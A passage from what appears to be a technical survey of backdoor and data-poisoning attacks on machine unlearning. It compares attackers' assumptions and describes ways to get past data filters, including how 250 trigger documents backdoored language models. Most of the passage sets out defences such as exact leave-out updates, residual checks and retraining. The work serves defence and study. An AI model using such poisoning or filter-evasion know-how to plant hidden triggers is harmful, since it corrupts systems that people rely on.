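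They also compared UBA-Inf with an older masking attack that does not optimise the masks. After full retraining, both attacks had a success rate of 100%. After PUMA, an approximate update, UBA-Inf's success rate was 80% and the older attack's was 50%. The attacker's calculations on the substitute network therefore raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points after PUMA but made no difference after retraining.

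Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, studied an attacker who guesses the wrong unlearning method. The attacker trains one image generator for triggers and another for masks, while simulating both the owner's training and the later deletion. All planted images keep their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, poisons made up 1% of the training data and masks 3%, and the attacker requested the deletion of 250 masks. With PUMA, the attack success rate rose from 13.7% to 87.0%. Success rates were generally highest when the attacker guessed the unlearning method correctly, but most wrong guesses also activated the backdoor. The attack also worked on different network designs.

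The table compares these assumptions. The attacks have different aims, so less knowledge does not necessarily make an attack more dangerous.

| Attack | Data the attacker has | Knowledge of the model and unlearning method | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-poison backdoor, Peinemann and colleagues | Summary figures only, such as the longest possible input | Type of model, training algorithm and regularisation; the attack involves no unlearning | Insert one example |
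| Slow-down attack, white-box, *Hard to Forget* | Other users' examples | The trained model and the unlearning algorithm | Alter less than 1% of the data and request its deletion |
| Slow-down attack, grey-box, *Hard to Forget* | Similar data | Type of model and the unlearning algorithm | Insert a few examples and request their deletion |
| UBA-Inf, Huang and colleagues | A tenth of the training data | A public substitute network; no particular unlearning method | Insert poisons and masks, then request deletion of the masks |
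| Clean deletion request, Arazzi and colleagues | The clean training set | Tested with five unlearning methods | Insert triggered images, then request deletion of clean ones |
| Two generators, Zhao and colleagues | Auxiliary data | A similar network and a guess at the unlearning method | Insert 4% of the data, then request deletion of some of it |

Some of these attacks make the strong assumption that the attacker can request deletions. Zhao and colleagues object that the clean images in the attack by Arazzi and colleagues are not the attacker's own. A real service would probably delete data only at the request of whoever submitted it. The backdoor in the ten-poison regression requires no request from the attacker, because the owner decides to remove the poisons.

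An attacker may even want the update to work. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* studies revocable backdoors, which the attacker later erases through unlearning. The leverage formula suggests that such an attacker should choose a trigger with low leverage, the opposite of what an attacker who wants the backdoor to survive should choose. An attacker who plans to erase the backdoor also has more reason to learn which update the owner runs, because a mistake would leave evidence in the model.

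### Should the owner plan for a knowing attacker?

Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a defence works, because a method is hard to keep secret and hard to replace once it leaks. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested existing attacks against five filters that remove unusual-looking examples before training. None of the attacks got past the filters. The filters looked effective because the designers of those attacks had mostly ignored defences.

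They then designed three attacks for an adversary who knows the filters, the training procedure and the clean data. Poisoned points equal to 3% of the training data raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. They admit that a real attacker might know less, but argue that a defence should still hold against one who knows all this.

One of Koh and colleagues' methods is designed to get past filters that discard any example far from its nearest neighbours. The attacker puts many poisons in the same place, so each one has close neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct points are enough for an optimal attack on a two-class logistic regression or support vector machine. Groups of near-identical poisons also defeat the rescaled update, so an attacker who was only trying to get past a filter could end up with poisons that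 survive unlearning.

They also warn that a larger λ can make a model easier to attack. In the ten-poison regression a larger λ weakened the backdoor, but their attacks aimed to lower general accuracy. A backdoor fails if the model cannot fit the poisons, but those poisons may still shift the model's decision boundary and so lower its accuracy. An owner who raises λ to stop backdoors should therefore check whether the model has become more vulnerable to attacks on accuracy.

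The attacker could also easily guess the update rule, since only a handful are in common use and the papers that introduced them give the formulas.

Real attackers probably have less freedom than this, because many owners scale or clip their inputs. The experiments in *Hard to Forget* divided every input by its own length, as the certified-removal bounds require. In the ten-poison regression with λ = 10, this scaling removes nearly all the benefit of tripling the trigger. Clipping each feature to between −1 and 1 would return the trigger to its original strength, and the update would then remove the backdoor. But both measures limit each poison separately, so an attacker can still add more poisons.

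Some attacks would also fail ordinary validity checks. Peinemann and colleagues reported that the alteration needed to activate their backdoor on CIFAR-10 was about four times as long as the longest clean image. Normal limits on pixel values would probably rule that out. In the Spambase emails, by contrast, the alteration stayed within the length of the clean data.

Many linear models take their features from a frozen network, which the owner does not retrain, and this also makes the attack harder. An attacker can add a phrase to a film review but cannot set one of the network's 512 output features to 3 without changing the others. The phrase will change many features at once, mostly in directions where clean reviews also vary, so its leverage may be low.

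If the network is public, however, the attacker can run thousands of candidate phrases through it and keep the one with the highest leverage. This may often be possible, since *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) found that 48% of 271 practitioners surveyed used third-party models and trained them further on their own data. The further training changes the features, so the attacker's copy would be only approximate. We don't know of a test of how well a phrase chosen this way would survive an influence-function update.

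Planning for a well-informed attacker makes most sense for an owner who uses the leave-out update, because only such an attacker is likely to defeat it. The attacker's knowledge matters less for the full-Hessian update, because an owner who assumes that attackers don't know the rule still has to worry about ordinary backdoors.

### Do owners use these updates?

There is little public evidence that any deployed product uses influence-function unlearning. Huang and colleagues point out that Google Analytics has an interface for deleting a user's data, and that OpenAI and Meta accept deletion requests for their AI products. But they do not say whether or how these companies then update their trained models, and a company can delete a database record without doing so.

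There also seems to be no published count of which Hessian the available software uses. Published methods use both kinds. The code for *Hard to Forget* is public, and the formula in the paper uses the full Hessian. An owner who adapts data-attribution software would probably use the full Hessian too, because attribution methods usually reuse one stored inverse.

The attacker may have to plant the data before the owner has chosen an unlearning method. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical process in which the service picks an algorithm after a request arrives, based on the type of data and model and on whether speed or thoroughness matters more.

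The owner of a small linear model may simply retrain it, which took Guo and colleagues only a couple of minutes or less on three of their four tasks. *Hard to Forget* quotes 2020 draft guidance from the UK's data protection authority, which warned that erasure might be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. If the owner retrains on a clean set, knowing the update rule won't help the attacker.

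### Can outsiders plant the data?

Almost every attack on unlearning depends on this step. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (November 2026) divides existing attacks into those that need preparation before the deletion, such as poisoning, and those that compare the model before and after it. Attackers use the second kind to recover private information, so an attacker who wants a backdoor has to prepare before the deletion.

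In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 72% of practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. To use a backdoor, an attacker must also submit inputs to the finished model. Only 4.7% of practitioners reported that outsiders could access both the training data and the model's inputs.

These figures may understate the risk. A private dataset can still contain data collected from public sources, where an attacker can alter it before the owner collects it. Among practitioners with closed training data, 47% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. The survey was voluntary, and about a quarter of the participants skipped at least one question about access. Spam filters are also more exposed than most systems, as the false "not spam" reports to Gmail show.

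Grosse and colleagues also criticise researchers for assuming that attackers control more data than is realistic. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training set, which few practitioners' systems would allow. This criticism applies less to backdoors with a rare trigger, which need few poisoned examples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. With 250 such documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

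The researchers inserted the poisoned documents themselves, so they measured how many an attacker needs, but not how hard it is to place them. For the difficulty of placing them, they rely on earlier work, which concluded that altering parts of the public web is practical. They say that outside contractors could plant examples in the smaller datasets used for later training, but that how feasible this is has been studied less.

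In a linear model, a few poisons are also enough for a dataset of any size if the owner keeps the ridge penalty λ fixed and clean data never contain the trigger, because the condition kt² > 2.4λ does not involve the number of clean examples. Guo and colleagues instead use a penalty that grows with the dataset. With their setting of 0.001 and a trigger value of 1, a linear regression on 12,000 examples needs about 29 poisons for the backdoor to survive the full-Hessian update, and a regression on a million examples needs about 2,400. At both sizes the attacker has to supply about 0.24% of the data, which is far below the shares that most backdoor papers assume but could still mean thousands of messages.

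## Which changes to the update remove the backdoor, and when is retraining better?

In linear regression, an owner with a complete list of the poisoned examples can remove the backdoor by changing the update in one way, subtracting the forget set's curvature from the Hessian before inverting it. Logistic regression may need several such steps, and the owner can check whether another is needed with one pass through the remaining data. These are also the first steps of retraining, so the owner of a small model saves little by stopping early.

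### Subtracting the forget set's curvature

The Woodbury identity reduces the leave-out update to a system with one equation per forgotten example. In linear regression, let U be the matrix whose columns are the k forgotten feature vectors, so that H_T = UUᵀ. Let r be the vector of the current model's errors, θ*·x − y, on those examples. The forget set's gradient is then Ur, and the update takes three steps.

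1. Use the stored inverse to calculate the k × k matrix K = UᵀH⁻¹U.
2. Solve (I − K)c = r for the k numbers in c.
3. Add H⁻¹Uc to the weights.

This follows from the identity itself, which is

(H − UUᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹U(I − K)⁻¹UᵀH⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by Ur and collecting terms gives H⁻¹U(I − K)⁻¹r.

The entries of c are the retrained model's errors on the forgotten examples. In the ten-poison regression, the poisoned model scores each poison at 0.82 instead of its planted label of 1, an error of −0.18. Every entry of K is 0.091, so each entry of c is −0.18/(1 − 10 × 0.091), or −1.99. The retrained model does score the poisons at −0.99, which is 1.99 below their label.

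The full-Hessian and rescaled updates also add H⁻¹Uc to the weights, but with the wrong c. The full-Hessian update sets c to r, and the rescaled update divides each error by one minus that example's own leverage.

| Update | c for each poison | Triggered score afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Hessian | −0.18 | +0.66 |
| Rescaled | −0.20 | +0.64 |
| Leave-out | −1.99 | −0.99 |

Rescaling fails on copies because it ignores the entries of K that link one example to another. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that rescaling added negligible running time in their experiments, so it is a good way to rank suspicious examples before the owner has a list. Once the owner has a list, solving the whole system takes little more work and handles copies correctly.

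Rounding errors can still prevent the update from being computed. Suppose a single poison has a trigger value of 10,000 in an otherwise unused feature, and λ = 1. Its leverage is about 1 − 10⁻⁸, which rounds to 1 in single precision, so the system has no solution. The owner can avoid this by adding up the curvature of the remaining examples instead of subtracting the poison's share from the total.

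### Checking the result

After any update, the owner can calculate the gradient residual by adding up the remaining examples' gradients at the new weights, together with the ridge term. J₋ has a curvature of at least λ in every direction, so its slope grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from the retrained model. This gives

‖θ − θ₋‖ ≤ ‖∇J₋(θ)‖ / λ

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to decide when to stop correcting a model. The inequality holds for any weights, whichever formula produced them, whereas the certified-removal bound is valid only for the leave-out update.

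After the full-Hessian update in the ten-poison regression, the residual has components of −1.63 along the ordinary feature and +1.63 along the trigger. Its length is 2.3 and the smallest curvature is 1, so the weights can be at most 2.3 from the retrained ones. The actual distance is only 1.6 because the curvature along the ordinary feature is 101, so the component of −1.63 there corresponds to an error of only 0.016. The owner would also notice that the update had barely shrunk the residual, which had a length of 2.5 before.

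The error in an input's score is at most the bound times the input's length. The triggered input has length √2, so a residual below 0.07 would guarantee a score within 0.1 of the retrained model's.

The check takes on the order of nd operations. For 30,000 examples and 3,000 features, that is 90 million operations, one three-thousandth of the work of forming the Hessian. The bound is less useful when λ is very small. With λ = 0.001, the same guarantee requires a residual below 0.00007, and many training programs stop well before reaching that precision. The check also cannot detect poisons missing from the owner's list, because the retrained model has learned from them too.

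A rule based on test accuracy would be much worse at catching a surviving backdoor. In *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021) suggest retraining when test accuracy has fallen too far since the original training. They use this fall to estimate how differently the updated and retrained models treat the deleted examples. When they deleted random examples from a single class, the two had a correlation of at least 0.88 on five of six datasets. But a backdoor hardly affects ordinary accuracy, so this rule would not trigger retraining.

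### Taking more Newton steps

If the residual is too large, the owner can recalculate the curvature at the new weights and take another Newton step. In the spam filter whose trigger word also appeared in 40 genuine spam messages, the attack still worked after one step. With λ = 1, the residual in the table is also the bound on the distance to the retrained weights.

| Newton steps | Weight on the trigger word | Score of the milder spam | Gradient residual | Distance from retrained weight |
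|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | −3.00 | 24.0 | 4.46 |
| 1 | −1.82 | −0.82 | 5.87 | 2.28 |
| 2 | −0.55 | +0.45 | 1.79 | 1.01 |
| 3 | +0.26 | +1.26 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | +0.45 | +1.45 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

The second step stops the attack, and a fifth would bring the distance below 0.00001. Near the minimum, the error after each step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. Zou and colleagues proved error bounds that follow the same pattern, including for steps after the second, in models with about as many features as examples.

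The owner must calculate each new step from the gradient of the remaining data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared Fisher, a method that uses this gradient, with Influence, which uses the gradient of the examples being deleted. Starting from a fully trained model, both methods give the same first step. After that, only the remaining data's gradient includes the errors from earlier steps.

Shang and colleagues studied owners who delete examples one at a time and publish a noisy model after each deletion. They proved that one to three Newton steps per deletion are enough, depending on whether the owner may privately keep the exact weights and whether the guarantee covers each published model separately or the whole series. The proof assumes normally distributed features, so an attacker could force the owner to take more steps. Their algorithm checks the residual after every step and, if it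 is still too large after the last one, runs gradient descent until it is small enough. In one set of tests, 14 of 3,000 deletions needed gradient descent.

Newton steps can also overshoot. In the earlier example with 84 poisons, the first step takes the trigger word's weight from −4 to +11, whereas retraining would give +1.96. The residual is then 11, so the check detects the problem. Further steps take the weight to 0.00, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.96. Ordinary Newton steps converge in this example, but they do not always do so from a distant starting point.

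Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, present a method that always converges. It adds curvature in proportion to the current residual. The added term keeps steps short while the model is far from the minimum and disappears as the model gets close. They proved that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, even if the old and retrained models are far apart.

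The method can be slow in practice. Its formula implies that the squared changes in the remaining examples' scores sum to at most 1 in each step. With 40 messages containing the trigger word, the word's weight can move by at most 0.16 per step, so the overshooting example would take at least 38 steps instead of five. A common alternative is to take ordinary Newton steps but shorten any that do not lower J₋ enough.

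Doikov and Koloskova also proved a bound on the distance between the old and retrained models. With ridge regularisation, the bound is proportional to the share of data removed and inversely proportional to the penalty. It also grows with the gradient of the loss on the removed data at the retrained model, which is small if that model predicts the removed examples well. The bound is larger for poisoned examples because the retrained model should disagree with their labels.

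### Screening, clipping and stronger regularisation

An owner who has calculated K can also find the group leverage, which is K's largest eigenvalue. The owner could then use the full-Hessian update only when the group leverage is below, say, 0.1, and otherwise take the leave-out step or retrain. If this rule excludes a full-Hessian update that would have worked, the owner uses more computing time but loses no accuracy.

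Screening examples for high leverage before training is less attractive. It would remove genuine but unusual messages, such as the only ones in a particular language, and the filter would then handle similar mail badly. Screening can also miss duplicated poisons, because each of k identical copies has a leverage below 1/k, while the average leverage in a training set of n messages with d features can be as high as d/n. With 3,000 features and 30,000 messages, both limits are 0.1 for ten copies, so each copy might look no more unusual than the average message, even though together they supply nearly all the curvature along the trigger.

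Clipping inputs to a fixed length or range prevents the rounding problem and limits the effect of a single poisoned example, although an attacker can still add more. Accuracy may fall if large values carry useful information. For example, a filter that clips word counts at 1 cannot distinguish a message that contains "invoice" once from one that repeats it 30 times.

The owner should choose the length limit without using the training data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis divided every input by the length of the longest one in the dataset, which satisfies the length condition for certified removal but does not protect against poisons. If one poison were a hundred times as long as any other example, it would have length 1 after the division, and every clean example would have length 0.01 or less.

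Stronger regularisation increases the number of poisons an attacker needs. In linear regression, if λ is ten times as large, the attacker needs about ten times as many poisons for the backdoor to survive the full-Hessian update. In the digit experiment in *Hard to Forget*, the same increase in λ lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points, a large loss for a partial defence.

With a large enough penalty, the choice of Hessian hardly matters. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits with a penalty coefficient of 0.5 and then deleted 30% of the examples. The leave-out and full-Hessian updates ended at distances of 0.246554 and 0.246557 from the retrained weights, respectively.

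### Is retraining cheap enough?

For a model with 3,000 features and 30,000 examples, forming the Hessian takes about 270 billion operations, which a modern laptop can do in seconds. Retraining by Newton's method takes several rounds, each of which forms the Hessian again. If the owner starts from the old weights, the first round is the leave-out update. So if retraining takes five rounds, the update is at most five times as fast, unless the owner has already computed and stored the Hessian.

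Published speed-ups are often much larger because papers compare the update with a slower way of retraining. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis retrained logistic regressions by stochastic gradient descent from random weights, with 20 to 1,000 passes through the data. These are their approximate results for a single leave-out step without added noise.

| Dataset | Features | Training examples | Passes used for retraining | Speed-up over retraining |
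|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 54 | 522,910 | 200 | 200× |
| HIGGS, simulated particle collisions | 28 | 9.9 million | 20 | 50× |
| Cats and ships | 3,072 | 20,000 | 500 | 5× |
| EPSILON, a benchmark dataset | 2,000 | 400,000 | 60 | 1.8× |

Splitting the deletions into eight batches and recalculating the Hessian for each made the update more accurate but slower. On the last two datasets, its speed-up over retraining fell to 1.03× and 0.35×, so on EPSILON the update took almost three times as long as retraining.

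When random noise was added to the training loss and the most examples were deleted, the Influence method was 20 times as fast as retraining on the cat and ship images and 2.5 times as fast on EPSILON. Its test accuracy was about 1.2% worse than a noise-free retrained model's, by a measure that gives roughly half the relative difference. The deleted examples were outliers from one class, chosen to reduce accuracy quickly, and none were planted backdoors.

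Retraining can also start from the old weights, because J₋ has only one minimum and the starting point does not affect the final answer. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) shows that continuing from the old weights gives the same accuracy guarantee as retraining from scratch, apart from the effects of stopping early and of any noise added for privacy.

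Stopping gradient descent early can leave a backdoor in place if training starts from the old weights. In the ten-poison regression, gradient descent from those weights takes 60 passes to correct the triggered label and 522 to bring the trigger's weight below 0.01. If it starts from zero, the first pass gives the ordinary feature its correct weight, and the trigger's weight stays at exactly zero because no remaining example contains the trigger. An owner who retrains by gradient descent should therefore start from zero, or first set the weight of every feature that no remaining example uses to zero.

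Newton's method avoids this problem because it divides the slope in each direction by the curvature there. Shang and colleagues compared it with gradient descent on data that varied much more in some directions than in others. They used conjugate gradients to calculate the Newton steps without forming a Hessian. When the guarantee covered the whole series of published models, gradient descent needed 125 to 132 times as many operations as Newton's method. Their data were clean, but a rare trigger creates the same kind of imbalance.

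An owner in a hurry could also retrain from scratch on a random fifth of the remaining examples. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis found that randomly deleting examples from all classes hardly changed a retrained model's accuracy until they had removed more than 90% of the data, so the resulting model could be a good temporary replacement. It would differ from the fully retrained model, but it would not have learned from any of the listed poisons.

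### When an update still pays

Updates can save time when an owner has to answer many separate deletion requests, and Qiao and colleagues designed theirs for this situation. They record how the weights change during training and use this record to calculate one correction vector for each training example. The owner then deletes examples by adding their vectors to the weights. The method never forms or inverts a Hessian.

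The test model was a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters, and 20% of its training examples were deleted one at a time. The retraining time in the table was calculated from the reported speed-ups, and all the accuracies for the updates include the effect of noise added for certification.

| Method | Preparation | Time for all deletions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-out | 2,550 s | 509 s | 86.25% |
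| Full-Hessian | 2,550 s | 23 s | 86.25% |
| Hessian-free | 220 s | 0.0073 s | 87.50% |
| Retraining after every request | none | about 680 s | 87.75% |

Including preparation time, the two Hessian methods took longer than retraining after every request. The Hessian-free method was about three times as fast as retraining overall and responded to each request almost instantly. The test favored this method because it used only about 1,000 training examples, judging by the size of the stored vectors. The method's preparation time grows with n²d, so for n = 30,000 examples and d = 3,000 features, preparation would take about ten times as many operations as forming the Hessian.

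The Hessian-free method is also unsafe for removing backdoors. It computes each example's correction vector using curvature that includes that example. If training runs to convergence with a constant step size, the vector approaches H⁻¹g, the full-Hessian step for that example. Adding the vectors for ten copies of a poison therefore gives the full-Hessian update for all ten, which would leave 91% of the gap in the ten-poison regression.

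An owner who regularly receives requests cannot easily tell which ones involve poisoned data. It would be safer to use the leave-out update for each request, check the residual, and take more steps or retrain when the residual is too large.

An update may also help with very large datasets, but having many examples doesn't necessarily make the computation slow. HIGGS has 9.9 million examples but only 28 features, so forming its Hessian takes about 8 billion operations, less than a second of arithmetic on a laptop. The update is more useful when reading the data is slow, for example when it is spread over many machines. Even then, linear regression doesn't need an approximation. The owner can store the sums of xxᵀ and xy over all examples, subtract the forget set's share from each, and solve for the exact retrained weights without reading the remaining data. Logistic regression has no such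 fixed sums, so checking the residual requires a full pass over the data.

The same methods can also spare an owner from retraining a whole neural network. Izzo and colleagues point out that it is often enough to use every layer except the last as a fixed way to calculate features, and to retrain only the last layer as a linear or logistic regression. Updating the last layer takes much less computation than retraining the network, although retraining that layer exactly may take almost as little.

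This works for a backdoor only if the earlier layers never learned from the poisons. If they did, they may turn any triggered image into features typical of the attacker's class, in which case even an exactly retrained last layer would give those images the attacker's label. An owner who downloaded a clean network and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data does not have this problem.
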